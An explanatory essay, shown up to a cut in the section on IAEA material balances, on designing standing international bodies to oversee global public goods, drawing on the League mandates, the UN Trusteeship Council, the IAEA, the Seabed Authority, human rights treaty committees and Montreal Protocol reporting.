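# Designing standing international bodies to oversee global public goods

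## Global public goods and the trusteeship model

A standing international body has permanent members, staff and duties, unlike a conference or a single mission. States have set up many, including the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which writes the common rules for international flights. Some of these bodies look after things that every country depends on but almost no country could secure alone, such as an intact ozone layer or a world without smallpox. To design one, governments have to decide who sits on it, what information it receives, whether it may carry out its own inspections, and what happens when it finds something wrong. Governments have dealt with these questions in practice since 1920, when the League of Nations began to supervise the government of former German and Ottoman lands.

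### What countries share

A global public good is a benefit that countries cannot easily deny one another and that one country's use does not reduce for the rest. The ozone layer is the standard example. It shields Brazil whether or not Brazil has given up the chemicals that destroy it, and Brazil's protection takes nothing away from Japan's. Because a country will get the benefit anyway, it has reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding. Within a country, the state overcomes free-riding by force, through taxes and conscription. The economist Scott Barrett, in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), starts from the fact that no authority can compel countries in this way. The United Nations cannot tax, and no state has to join a treaty. An agreement to supply a global public good therefore has to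 enforce itself, meaning that each member does better by keeping to it than by breaking it.

The global commons are areas or resources that lie outside any state's territory and can be used up. In a high-seas fishery, every tonne that one fleet lands is a tonne fewer for the others. Patrols and licences could in principle keep outsiders away, but international law does not permit this on the high seas. Barrett thinks the similarity between commons and public goods probably matters more than the difference, because free-riding undermines both. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), the UN Secretary-General acknowledges that neither term has an agreed definition, and lists the usual four commons as the high seas, the atmosphere, Antarctica and outer space. The atmosphere is thus a commons, while the ozone layer inside it is a public good. It is even less settled whether the safety of advanced AI is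 either one.

The term "public good" is also easily stretched too far. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) counts the protection of human rights as a global public good, arguing that people everywhere suffer in sympathy with the victims. In *Book Review*, Anomaly (2009) replies that by this reasoning, covering up massacres would serve as well as preventing them, and might cost less. Anomaly would reserve the term for outcomes that people actually want, whatever their moral views, and exclude those that some moral theory says they should want. The distinction matters in designing an oversight body, because members who all want the ozone layer intact still need a way to trust one another but do not need to be persuaded of the aim.

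### Totals, weakest links and best shots

Public goods differ in how the efforts of separate countries combine. Write x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_N for what each of N countries contributes, and Q for the amount that everyone ends up enjoying. Barrett distinguishes three cases:

- Summation: Q = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N. Only the total matters.
- Weakest link: Q = min(x₁, …, x_N). The smallest contribution sets the level for all.
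- Best shot: Q = max(x₁, …, x_N). The largest single effort is enough.

Cutting the emissions that thin the ozone layer or warm the climate is a summation good, since a tonne counts the same wherever it comes from. Each country has some reason to cut by itself, but only until cutting the next tonne costs more than it is worth to that country, even though the world would benefit from further cuts until the cost exceeded the value to all countries combined. With a hundred similar countries, each would stop when cutting the last tonne cost a hundredth of its value to all of them together. Worse, when only some countries cut, polluting industry tends to move to the others.

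Two countries can often police such a bargain themselves. If Canada and the United States agree to clean up the Great Lakes and one cheats, the other can go back to polluting, and both know it. This threat is weaker among many countries, because those that carry it out hurt themselves and one another to punish a single defector. When the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the other parties went ahead without it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone had a better threat. They restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 they also paid developing countries the extra cost of complying. Barrett credits the design for much of the difference. Anomaly thinks this explanation is incomplete, because cheap substitutes existed for the ozone-destroying chemicals and not for fossil fuels, which made a strict treaty far easier to write. That seems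 right, and it limits what good design alone can be expected to achieve. It is still fairly clear that the overseer of a summation good needs comparable figures from every large contributor each year, and a penalty that the other members would really impose. It can tolerate small gaps, since a country like Monaco emits too little to have much effect on the climate.

An overseer of a weakest-link good cannot let any country fail. In the smallpox campaign, one government's failure would have undone the work of all the rest. Outside aid of about $98 million over some ten years brought savings of roughly $1.35 billion a year, which at a 3% discount rate are worth $45 billion, or 459 times the outlay. The campaign still nearly failed. The poor countries where the disease persisted paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating it at home, and only about a third of the outside money came from contributions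 that the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, had made compulsory. Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly". The overseer of such a good must reach every country and bring money and skill to those least able to do their part, since catching cheats would not have helped a government that could not afford vaccinators. Defence against a deliberately released germ is also a weakest-link good, but there the weak point may be someone who is hiding.

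Best-shot goods need much less monitoring because an overseer has few contributions to police. An American charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both polio vaccines, which the whole world uses. If the country that benefits most gains more than the whole cost, it will probably pay for the good alone. If only the combined benefits exceed the cost, several countries have to share it, as European governments did under the 1953 treaty that set up the physics laboratory CERN. The overseer's work is to raise the money, settle who will do the job and see that the result reaches the other countries. Without an overseer, the countries able to produce these goods do so for their own reasons. In 2000, for example, about a tenth of global health research funds went to the diseases that make up 90% of the burden on the world's poorest people.

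### What a standing body adds

Treaty rules reflect what their drafters foresaw. When the lung disease SARS broke out in China in the early 2000s, the International Health Regulations required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret and, as Barrett notes, broke no duty to report under the Regulations. Governments later revised them. The WHO was already a standing body, so permanence alone does not keep rules up to date, but it does make them easier to change. Under the WHO's constitution, regulations that its Assembly adopts bind every member that does not explicitly reject them, whereas an ordinary treaty binds only the states that join it.

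A periodic conference can also change rules, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did in 1990, but it has no one at work between meetings. A standing body can receive a complaint the week it is sent, question a government and follow up on its answer the next year. The UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised eleven territories after the Second World War, worked this way in the 1950s. According to the United Nations' *Article 87*, a legal survey of the Council's practice, its report on each territory listed, by topic, UN organs' earlier recommendations and what the governing state had since told them about carrying these out, so a recommendation that a government had ignored would appear again the following year.

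The Secretary-General, however, argues in *Our Common Agenda* that better governance of the commons "does not require new institutions", only new resolve and new ways of working. This is a fair warning against creating bodies for show, but a standing body need not be new. The same report invites states to consider giving the existing Trusteeship Council a new role.

### From mandates to trust territories

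After the First World War, the victors held lands that had belonged to Germany and the Ottoman Empire, and agreed not to annex them. Instead, one state governed each territory as a "mandate" on behalf of the League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant, which the United Nations' *Question of Palestine* reproduces in full, established this system. It called the well-being of the inhabitants "a sacred trust of civilization" and entrusted their tutelage to "advanced nations".

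The encyclopedia article *The Trusteeship Council* describes three classes of League mandate. Class A covered Middle Eastern territories that the League thought close to independence: Iraq, Palestine and Transjordan under Britain, and Syria and Lebanon under France. Class B covered African territories for which independence was a distant prospect: Tanganyika under Britain, Ruanda-Urundi under Belgium, and the Cameroons and Togoland, each divided between Britain and France. Class C covered territories with virtually no prospect of self-government: South West Africa under South Africa, Western Samoa under New Zealand, New Guinea and Nauru under Australia, and some Pacific islands under Japan. The governing states could run Class C territories as "integral portions" of their own.

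Every governing state owed the League's Council an annual report. A Permanent Mandates Commission examined the reports and advised the Council, but it could not enforce its advice. *Booked*, a Dissent interview about the historian Susan Pedersen's work on the League, describes the system as a compromise from the start, in which the conquerors kept actual control and in return accepted some international oversight, mostly by former colonial officials. The Covenant did not oblige the governing states to prepare anyone for self-rule.

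The United Nations took over the idea when the League ended in 1946, and changed the aim. Article 76, in *Chapter XII* of the UN Charter, committed the new trusteeship system to the inhabitants' progress "towards self-government or independence", so a government that took on a trust territory was in effect promising to end its own rule there. The conclusion of Pedersen's history *The Guardians* (2015) traces what the new system kept from the mandates, what it dropped, and how Ralph Bunche, then an American official, helped develop it. China had wanted the UN to govern all the territories directly, and the United States at first agreed. The conference that wrote the Charter settled instead on individual agreements, each of which named an "administering authority" to govern the territory and set the terms. That authority had full legislative, executive and judicial power, but not sovereignty.

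The General Assembly supervised the trust territories with the help of the Trusteeship Council, where states that ran territories had as many seats as states that did not. The one exception was the Pacific islands that the United States had taken from Japan. It held them as a "strategic area", which put them under the Security Council and allowed the United States to close parts of them for security reasons.

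Seven states ran the eleven territories. The outcomes below follow the United Nations' *List of former Trust and Non-Self-Governing Territories*.

| Trust territory | Administering authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | Independence as Rwanda and Burundi, 1962 |
| Somaliland | Italy | Independence as Somalia, with British Somaliland, 1960 |
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | Independence, 1961; now part of Tanzania |
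| British Cameroons | United Kingdom | North joined Nigeria, south joined Cameroon, 1961 |
| French Cameroons | France | Independence as Cameroon, 1960 |
| British Togoland | United Kingdom | Union with the Gold Coast as Ghana, 1957 |
| French Togoland | France | Independence as Togo, 1960 |
| Nauru | Australia, also for New Zealand and the United Kingdom | Independence, 1968 |
| New Guinea | Australia | Independence as part of Papua New Guinea, 1975 |
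| Western Samoa | New Zealand | Independence, 1962 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | Northern Marianas a US commonwealth, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands in free association with the US, 1990; Palau likewise in free association, 1994 |

Article 87 of the UN Charter (*Chapter XIII*) gave the General Assembly and the Trusteeship Council three ways to supervise trust territories, and the government being supervised had a part in each. They could consider reports from that government, called the administering authority, which had to answer a yearly questionnaire from the Council on political, economic, social and educational conditions. They could accept petitions and examine them in consultation with the administering authority. They could also arrange periodic visits to the territory at times the administering authority had agreed to.

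### How far the comparison goes

These territories are worth studying because one party held power over something in which others had a stake, and had to account for its use of that power to a body on which others also sat. A state that licenses chemical plants, registers fishing fleets or keeps dangerous germs in its laboratories has much the same relation to the rest of the world. *Our Common Agenda* reports that earlier commissions and Secretaries-General, along with some member states, proposed redirecting the Trusteeship Council, idle since 1994, to the global commons.

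The trust territories had inhabitants, whose interests were "paramount" under Article 73 of the UN Charter and who had a claim to govern themselves. Supervisors could therefore judge progress by whether a territory had moved closer to self-rule, and their work would end when it became self-governing. The ozone layer and the high seas have no population to govern itself, so a body overseeing them needs another measure of progress and may have to continue indefinitely. The source of the supervisors' power also differs. An administering authority governed under an agreement with the UN, and supervisors could hold it to those terms. A state needs no such agreement to build a chemical industry, so supervisors have no equivalent terms to enforce.

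The trusteeship model's colonial origin is a harder problem than the fact that global public goods have no inhabitants. The League of Nations' mandate system rested on the belief that some peoples were "not yet able to stand by themselves", and it let the powers that held the territories define those peoples' welfare. A modern body in which the most advanced states act as trustees for everyone else would invite suspicion of colonialism, and that suspicion would be partly justified.

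The list of trust territories also suggests that governments' consent to supervision would be hard to win. Article 77 of the Charter allowed three kinds of territory into the system: old mandates, lands taken from enemy states in the Second World War, and any others that their rulers chose to put there. Ten of the eleven trust territories were old mandates, and the other, Somaliland, had been a colony of defeated Italy. No colonial power volunteered any of its own possessions, although by the United Nations' count 750 million people lived in territories that did not govern themselves in 1945. Governments accepted supervision of territories that other powers had lost, but an overseer of global public goods would need their consent to supervise what they already hold.

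## Members, votes and money

Before a government consents to supervision, it will want to know who the supervisors are, how they vote and who pays them. The League of Nations and the United Nations supervised many of the same territories, but settled these questions in nearly opposite ways.

### The League's experts

The Permanent Mandates Commission was made up of individuals, not governments. It began with nine members, five from countries without mandates and four from countries that held them, according to a 1920 press report, *League Approves the Mandate Plan*. The League's Council added a tenth seat in 1927 so that a German could join. The Council chose members for their personal competence and barred them from any post that made them directly dependent on their government, which kept out serving officials and officers but not professors. The League paid them 100 gold francs a day plus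 travel, according to *The Mandates* (Grey River Argus, 1920), a New Zealand newspaper report.

The Commission sent the Council its observations on each territory, along with any comments from the governing state. The Council normally needed a unanimous vote to act, and the governing state had a seat when the Council discussed its mandate, so in principle it could block a decision against itself.

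In *The Guardians*, Pedersen finds that mandate powers had to explain themselves in public to people they could not instruct, but not that they governed better than ordinary colonial rulers. When South Africa claimed sovereignty over South West Africa in the 1920s, the Permanent Mandates Commission kept objecting, and in 1929 the League's Council agreed that a mandate did not confer sovereignty in the traditional sense. South Africa went on governing much as before, but it could not get the League's approval to annex the territory.

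The clearest test of the members' independence came in June 1939, after Britain decided to limit Jewish immigration and land purchases in Palestine. Members from Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland concluded that they could not call the policy compatible with the mandate. Those from Britain, France and Portugal thought circumstances would justify it if the Council did not object. Nationality evidently still mattered, since the British member backed British policy, but the Belgian member went against Britain even though Belgium also held a mandate. War broke out before the Council took up the question.

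### Two equal sides

Governments held the seats on the Trusteeship Council. Article 86 of the UN Charter gave a seat to every state that ran a trust territory and to any permanent member of the Security Council that did not. The General Assembly then elected enough other states, for three-year terms, to make the number of members without trust territories equal to the number with them. In the late 1950s each group had seven members, according to the United Nations' *Article 86*. The group without trust territories consisted of China, the Soviet Union and five elected members, including India and Haiti. The Council kept the same balance in its committees.

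The inhabitants of trust territories had no seats on the Trusteeship Council. The General Assembly recommended that they take part in the Council's work, but the Council adopted no procedure for this. Some administering authorities included inhabitants in their own delegations, as New Zealand did with three Samoans, but these inhabitants then spoke as part of the government the Council was supervising. In 1959 Nauru's local council asked for a place in Australia's delegation whenever the Trusteeship Council discussed a visiting mission's report on the island. Australia had no objection in principle and promised to bear the idea in mind.

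Each member of the Trusteeship Council had one vote, decisions needed a majority of those voting, and no member had a veto. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure for the Trusteeship Council* (1947), abstentions did not count as votes, and a tie led to a second vote at the next meeting or after a short recess. If that vote produced no majority, the proposal failed. Supporters of a criticism therefore needed at least one member of the other side to vote with them or abstain, even if their own side voted together.

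Tied votes often defeated proposals in the United Nations Trusteeship Council, which had equal numbers of members that administered trust territories and members that did not. *Article 89*, a United Nations study, counts 49 proposals that failed after two successive ties over four sessions in 1955 and 1956, and only three others on which a second vote broke the tie. Most of the 49 were parts of texts that the Council went on to adopt, or alternatives to them, so a tie usually defeated a clause rather than the whole decision. Seven, however, concerned actions that the General Assembly had recommended to the Council. Equal numbers thus gave the administering members some protection from the Assembly, where they were a small minority.

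A tied vote also leaves the existing decision in place. In 1955 a petitioner from the French Cameroons asked the Council to reconsider its refusal to hear him. Six members voted to do so and six against, so the refusal stood. (Italy had not yet joined the UN, and the Council had twelve members.) Members with and without territories did not always vote as blocs. In early 1956 the Council refused to hear three political organisations from the same territory by 7 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions, so at least two members without territories did not vote for a hearing.

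Later that year the Council failed to adopt any of three alternative conclusions about one territory's progress towards self-government. Some members wanted to show the Assembly the failed drafts, while others wanted to report only that the Council had not agreed. The Council voted 7 to 6, with 1 abstention, to show the drafts, and would have tied if the abstaining member had voted no. A body with two equal sides would do well to publish failed drafts automatically, because otherwise a tie can also conceal what the members disagreed about.

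*The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1969) quotes Bailey, a writer on the UN, who counted parity between administering and non-administering states among the reasons for the trusteeship system's success. Neither side could pass a resolution the other found unacceptable, so both looked for compromises, and the Council's approach became more technical than political. The number of tied votes suggests that this is only partly right. Parity probably did keep the administering states involved, but it did so by letting them block any criticism they disliked when they voted together.

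### How the balance failed

Article 86 of the UN Charter required the Trusteeship Council to have as many members that administered trust territories as members that did not. The second group consisted of the permanent members of the Security Council that administered no territory, plus enough elected members to make the two groups equal. This was possible only while there were at least as many administering states as permanent members without territories. But the Council was working to end trusteeship, and whenever a state gave up its last territory, the administering group lost a member. If that state was a permanent member of the Security Council, it also joined the other group.

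In *The Future Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1959), Bailey predicted that the Council would have difficulty keeping equal numbers of members that ran trust territories and members that did not. In 1960 Italy would lose its seat when Somaliland became independent, and France would join the members without territories when it gave up Togoland and the Cameroons. The founders of the UN did not seem to have foreseen this. The Assembly could restore the balance for a time by electing fewer members as terms ran out, but this could no longer work after Nauru became independent in January 1968. Only Australia and the United States still ran territories, while four permanent members (Britain, China, France and the Soviet Union) did not. Liberia, the last elected member, served until the end of that year. After Papua New Guinea became independent in 1975, the United States was the only member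 that still ran a territory.

Governments disagreed about whether the Trusteeship Council could lawfully have unequal numbers of administering and non-administering states. An early United Nations paper had treated equal numbers as a condition for setting up the Council, and in 1959 Pakistan's delegate argued that without parity "it is not a Trusteeship Council, but something else". On the opposite reading, the Charter's parity clause governed only elections and was meant to stop the administering states from outnumbering the rest. The Soviet delegate insisted in 1959 that the Council could not be allowed to meet with the wrong membership, but by 1967 the Soviet Union held that an excess of non-administering states was no reason to amend the Charter. Member states did not amend it, and the Council continued to operate.

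The unequal numbers did not make the Trusteeship Council much harder on the United States. Two American allies, Britain and France, drafted the Council's conclusions on the American-run Pacific Islands by themselves until 1992, according to the United Nations' *Article 83*. The Council still formally exists, and the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* web page lists the five permanent members of the Security Council as its members. Anyone who wanted to revive it to oversee the global commons would have to start with those five.

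### Seats reserved by interest

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a Board of Governors with a fixed 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state in any of eight regions that the ten leave out. In practice this yields thirteen members, who serve for one year. The General Conference, in which every member state sits, elects the other 22 for two-year terms, spread across the regions. Countries can therefore gain or lose seats as their nuclear industries grow or fall behind, without a change to the founding treaty.

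Each governor on the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member Board has one vote. The budget needs two-thirds of those voting, and most other decisions need a simple majority. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. That was more than two-thirds of the votes cast but less than two-thirds of all members (24), so how a body counts abstentions can matter as much as the size of the majority it needs. No governor has a veto, but the Board depends on the Security Council to enforce its findings, and permanent members there can block action against their allies (Rost 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*).

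The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, goes further in dividing seats by interest. Its Council has 36 members, elected for four years from five groups:

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States that consume or import the most of the minerals found on the seabed |
| Investors | 4 | States among the eight with the largest investments in seabed mining |
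| Exporters | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals, including at least two developing countries |
| Special interests | 6 | Developing countries that are, for example, populous, landlocked or made up of islands |
| Regions | 18 | States chosen to balance the regions across the whole Council |

The Council first tries to reach consensus, and some decisions, including the adoption of mining rules, always require it. Other substantive decisions can go to a vote, where they need a two-thirds majority of those voting. The consumers, the investors and the exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries from the last two groups form a fourth. A proposal fails if a majority in any one chamber opposes it, so three investor states could defeat a measure that the other 33 members supported.

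The rule is reversed for mining applications. If the Authority's technical commission recommends an application, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds vote to reject it, including a majority in every chamber. Two of the four investor states could therefore prevent a rejection by voting for the application, even if a company from one of them had submitted it. Industrial countries, many of which had refused to join on the original terms, accepted the Authority in 1994 because of the interest-group seats. But the resulting voting rules make it much easier to block a restriction on mining than to block a mining application.

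The League had tried a milder way of representing interests on its Permanent Central Opium Board, whose eight members oversaw the legal trade in narcotics (League of Nations, 1945). The treaty required members to be independent of their governments and called for a fair balance between those who knew the countries that made the drugs and those who knew the countries that consumed them. This gave the board both kinds of knowledge without giving either side a block of votes.

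### Who pays

Most international bodies are funded mainly by assessed dues, with each member required to pay a share that reflects its national income. Members get no extra votes for paying more and cannot choose which work their dues support. This should make the bodies independent, but the arrangement fails when a large contributor does not pay.

The UN caps any one state's share of its regular budget at 22%, and the United States is assessed at that maximum. At the end of 2025, members owed a record $1.57 billion, against a budget of about $3.7 billion for the year. In January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to governments warning of "imminent financial collapse" and said that cash could run out by July. By the UN's count in early February, the United States owed $2.19 billion to the regular budget, including its dues for 2026, and another $2.4 billion for peacekeeping.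 It paid about $160 million later that month.

The UN's rules made the shortage worse. At the end of a budget period it must credit members with whatever it did not spend, even if it underspent because members had not paid. In January 2026 it therefore had to credit them with $227 million that it had never collected. Its penalty for late payment is also weak. A member that falls two full years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but it keeps its vote, and any veto, in the Security Council.

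Oversight was among the work that suffered. The UN's human rights committees, which question governments about how they carry out the treaties they have joined, held 103 of these reviews in 2025, down from 145 in 2024. A government can weaken an oversight body in this way without targeting it, by ceasing to fund the whole organization.

The League of Nations also had members that fell behind on their contributions, and in 1934 its Assembly appointed five people, as individuals, to negotiate settlements with them. The committee that worked out each member's share of the costs was also made up of individuals at first, but the League later gave its seats to governments. Governments accepted independent experts on colonial rule, but they apparently wanted their own delegates on matters involving their own money.

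Voluntary contributions bring in more money than dues, but donors can choose what to pay for and when to stop. The WHO came to rely on them for most of its budget, and in 2022 its members agreed to raise dues in stages to half of its core budget. The United States, its largest contributor, then left in January 2026 with about $260 million in dues unpaid. The IAEA pays for most of its inspection work from dues, but it relied at first on voluntary contributions for its extra monitoring in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, which cost roughly €9 million a year. An inspector funded this way has to ask for money from governments with strong views about what the inspection should find.

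A body can also charge those whose activity it oversees. The Seabed Authority charges $500,000 to process an application to explore for minerals, and its contractors pay an annual fee. This income continues when a government withholds its dues, but it also gives the Authority a financial reason to approve more contracts. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem by making states that possess chemical weapons pay for verifying their destruction. The charge covers only the cost of verification and ends once all the weapons are destroyed, so the inspectors gain nothing from a larger stockpile.

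## Regular reports

Supervisors, whoever funds them, get most of their information from the governments they supervise. Regular reports cost far less than inspections and can cover every member every year, but each government reports on its own conduct. Supervisors can still learn a good deal from these reports if they choose their questions well and have other information to compare the answers with.

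### The yearly examination

Article 88 of the UN Charter required each administering authority to base its yearly report on the Trusteeship Council's questionnaire. Australia, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States drafted the first version. All except Mexico ran a trust territory or were about to, so governments that would have to answer the questions had a large part in writing them.

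The questions in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Provisional Questionnaire* (1947) were still probing. There were 247 of them, plus a statistical appendix. Authorities had to report any collective violence they had used police or troops against, what had caused it and what they had done about the causes. They also had to give five years of wage rates, the number of cubic feet of space per prisoner, and the number of theatres and cinemas. Question 246 was probably the most useful for supervision, because it required authorities to explain what they had done about earlier recommendations.

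Under the rules of the UN Trusteeship Council, the questionnaire stayed in force from year to year, and authorities had six months' notice of any change. They had six months after the end of each year to send their reports. The Council considered each report at its first regular session that began more than six weeks after the report arrived.

The examination followed a fixed order, which the United Nations describes in its study of the Council's work in 1955 and 1956. An administering authority could send a "special representative", an official who knew the territory well, and in practice always did. This official opened with a statement on recent developments. Council members then questioned the official, usually over several meetings, and held a general debate about how the authority was governing. The Council then appointed a committee to draft conclusions and recommendations, discussed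 the draft and adopted it. The result became a chapter of the Council's annual report to the General Assembly.

According to an early United Nations paper on the procedure, members would use the questioning to fill gaps in the written report. Administering authorities disliked the questioning. In a debate of June 1954, reproduced in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records*, New Zealand's delegate complained that members often treated the special representative like a witness in court. Belgium's delegate thought that they asked questions to stir up controversy rather than to learn anything. Syria's delegate replied that they only wanted unclear passages explained. The questioning made an official answer in public for matters that the authority could have left out of a written report.

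Each main section of the Council's conclusions ended with a summary of individual members' opinions. In the same debate, the Soviet delegate explained that when a tied vote kept a criticism out of the conclusions, the Assembly could read it only in that part of the report.

Delegates also disagreed about what counted as an answer. The administering authorities preferred to write a continuous account of the year. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records, Tenth Session, 389th Meeting*, from March 1952, Belgium's delegate argued that a list of answers made every question look equally important, while a continuous account let the authority dwell on the main events. El Salvador's delegate replied later that month that the Charter called for specific replies to specific questions, and that a report need not "read as a novel". Britain offered to add an index showing where to find each answer,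 according to the UN Trusteeship Council's *Official Records, Tenth Session, 408th Meeting* (1952). An index would have helped, but numbered answers seem better for supervision because readers can immediately see when one is missing and compare this year's answers with last year's.

### Late reports and long ones

*Article 88*, a United Nations study of how the Council applied that article, reports that by the mid-1950s the administering authorities were generally missing their six-month deadline. The exceptions were Italy, which reported on Somaliland, and New Zealand, which reported on Western Samoa. The Council examined reports on the other African territories in January, a little more than a year after the end of the year they covered, when the oldest events in them were two years old. An authority could also ask for more time. The United Nations notes that the Council put off the 1957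 report on Ruanda-Urundi until the summer of 1959 at Belgium's request.

Late reports weakened the questioning too. India's delegate told the Council in 1954 that the reports arrived too late for the government in Delhi to study them and send instructions. Each came in only one language, English or French. The secretariat prepared a working paper on every territory, but delegates received it only a day or two before the examination. Australia's delegate promised to try to keep to the deadline, and asked the Council to be lenient if that proved impossible.

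The reports were also too long. The General Assembly had asked the Council for a comprehensive account of every territory every year, and Syria's delegate objected to yearly descriptions of the climate. Belgium's delegate said the Council's report had become so hard to read that the Assembly was asking for special reports on the subjects it cared about, which made the reporting longer still. The Belgian delegate also thought that the Council made too many recommendations, and saw no need to repeat every year that medical and educational services should be developed. Supervisors can follow up a recommendation only if they can tell whether the government has carried it out, and almost any government can show that it has developed its schools a little.

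In 1954 the Secretary-General suggested that the Council write a comprehensive report on each territory only every third year and, in each of the other years, a shorter account of that year's changes. The Soviet delegate opposed this as a restriction on information. Haiti's delegate warned that newly elected members with small staffs relied on the repetition because they could not easily consult old reports. The Assembly approved the plan on a trial basis for every territory except Somaliland, and the Council timed each full report to coincide with its examination of a visiting mission's findings. The administering authorities still had to report every year.

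The arrangement was sensible because the yearly report kept up the pressure, and the Council did its most thorough work in the year when it also had its own mission's account. Haiti's objection was fair in 1954, but a body can now meet it with little effort by keeping the background facts about each member on one public page.

Changing the questions took much longer than shortening the reports. In March 1952 Iraq's delegate, who chaired the committee revising the questionnaire, told the Council that the committee could not finish because some administering authorities had not sent comments. That June the Council approved a new version, the 48-page *Questionnaire, as approved by the Trusteeship Council at its 414th meeting* (UN Trusteeship Council, 1952). In 1953 the Assembly asked for a separate questionnaire for each territory. By 1956 a sub-committee had proposed changes for New Guinea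 alone, and had decided that six other territories might leave the system too soon to justify the work. A government that dislikes a question can evidently delay it for years by not commenting, so an overseer should set a deadline for comments and proceed without any that are late.

### More reports than reviewers

The UN's human rights committees have the same problem on a larger scale. Each of the main treaties has its own committee of independent experts, who question governments in public about their written reports and publish recommendations. States must report every five years under the Convention on the Rights of the Child (196 parties), at least every four years under the convention on discrimination against women (189 parties) and every two years under the convention on racial discrimination (182 parties).

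If every government kept to these schedules, the three treaties alone would produce about 177 reports a year. In 2025, the UN's cash shortage cut the committees' meeting time. At that year's pace, all the committees together would need about 21 months to review one year's reports under the three treaties, even if they did nothing else.

The committees have coped only because many governments report late, some by more than ten years. Governments benefit from not reporting because it delays their questioning. Those that report on time join a queue, and the committee may have to ask them for newer information by the time their turn comes. Committees can examine a country that has sent no report, but this leaves less time for those that have.

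The General Assembly tried to reduce the workload in 2014 by limiting periodic reports to 21,200 words. Most committees also offer governments a simpler procedure, in which the committee sends its questions first and the government's answers serve as the report. This resembles the Trusteeship Council's questionnaire, except that the experts write new questions for each country. These changes save reading and translation, but they don't add meeting time, which limits how many governments the experts can question. The committees' chairs have proposed a fixed calendar with a full review every eight years and a lighter one in between. That would at least end the advantage of reporting late, since each government would be reviewed on schedule whether or not it had submitted a report.

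### Counting chemicals

Parties to the Montreal Protocol report on much less, and almost all of them do it. Every year each government fills in forms with the amounts of each controlled substance that its country produced, imported and exported. The basic sum is simple:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The treaty does not count the amounts that companies destroy or use up as raw material for other chemicals, and governments report these separately. It limits the rest to a percentage of the country's level in earlier years, called the baseline. To check whether a country has complied, the secretariat mostly has to compare two numbers.

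The deadline for the 2024 figures was 30 September 2025. The table combines counts from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, which the parties adopted in November 2025, and its *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

| Date | Parties that had reported 2024 data | Share of all 198 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 74 | 37% |
| 30 September 2025 | 170 | 86% |
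| 31 October 2025 | 194 | 98% |
| July 2026 | 197 | over 99% |

Every party had reported for every year up to 2023, and 113 had already sent in their 2025 figures by 17 July 2026.

The parties follow a set procedure when data are missing. In November 2025 they named the four governments that had still not reported (Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland, and Sao Tome and Principe) and declared them in breach until their figures arrived. They then referred the cases to the Implementation Committee, a small group of governments that examines possible breaches. By the time it met the following July, only Armenia's data were missing. The committee urged Armenia to report, preferably by 15 September, without anyone having to judge its reasons for not reporting. The secretariat agreed to send a reminder shortly before that date.

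The secretariat also asks countries about small defects in their reports. Eight parties left cells blank in their forms for 2024, which could mean that they had used none of a substance or that nobody had counted. All eight confirmed that they meant zero. Six countries appeared to have broken their limits because of reporting mistakes, which they then corrected.

The secretariat can compare one government's trade figures with another's, since one country's export is another's import. For 2024, exporting governments named the destination of 99% of what they reported, while importing governments named the source of only 72%. The secretariat sent the export figures to the 161 countries named as destinations. It also offered the import figures to the 71 countries named as sources, but only 25 of them asked to see the details. This kind of cross-check takes few resources, but it works only if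 governments check the figures.

Even simple figures leave some room for manipulation. A country with a higher baseline is allowed to consume more, so governments have a reason to ask for upward revisions. Bosnia and Herzegovina and Morocco both went from possible breach to compliance after the parties agreed to revise their baselines, and five more requests were pending in July 2026. Such revisions may well be honest, because older records are often poor, but they deserve closer study than an ordinary yearly figure.

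This system differs from the human rights committees largely because of what governments have to report. A customs service and a few chemical companies can supply nearly all the Protocol's data, and the secretariat can check it between meetings. Fair trials and press freedom can't be measured in tonnes, so experts have to read reports, ask questions and make judgments. Even from perfect statistics on prison cells, for example, the Trusteeship Council could not have learned why the prisoners were there. An overseer should ask for figures where they show whether a government is meeting its duty, and save public questioning for what the figures miss. It should not drop a subject because it is hard to count.

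A complete set of reports can still be inaccurate. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that factories emit while making another refrigerant. Scientists' estimates of these emissions, based on measurements of the air, do not match what governments report. The Ozone Secretariat records that in 2025 the parties asked two of their expert panels to analyze the discrepancy further. It was still a concern when the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

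Air measurements usually cannot identify the factory responsible, and the error may be in the estimates as well as in the reports. Without the measurements, however, the parties would have had no reason to doubt the reports. The Protocol's fund for developing countries has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects to improve this monitoring.

### Declarations that inspectors can check

The IAEA requires more detailed reports than the Montreal Protocol does, because its inspectors expect to check a government's figures on site. A state that has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material, including the amount in each facility. It divides its facilities into areas where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. It reports changes in the stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, and submits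 a balance after each physical count.

The balance gives inspectors a number they can test. Write B for the amount at the beginning of the period, R for what the area received or produced, S for what it shipped out or used up, and E for the amount that the operator counted at the end. The material unaccounted for is then

M = (B + R − S) − E

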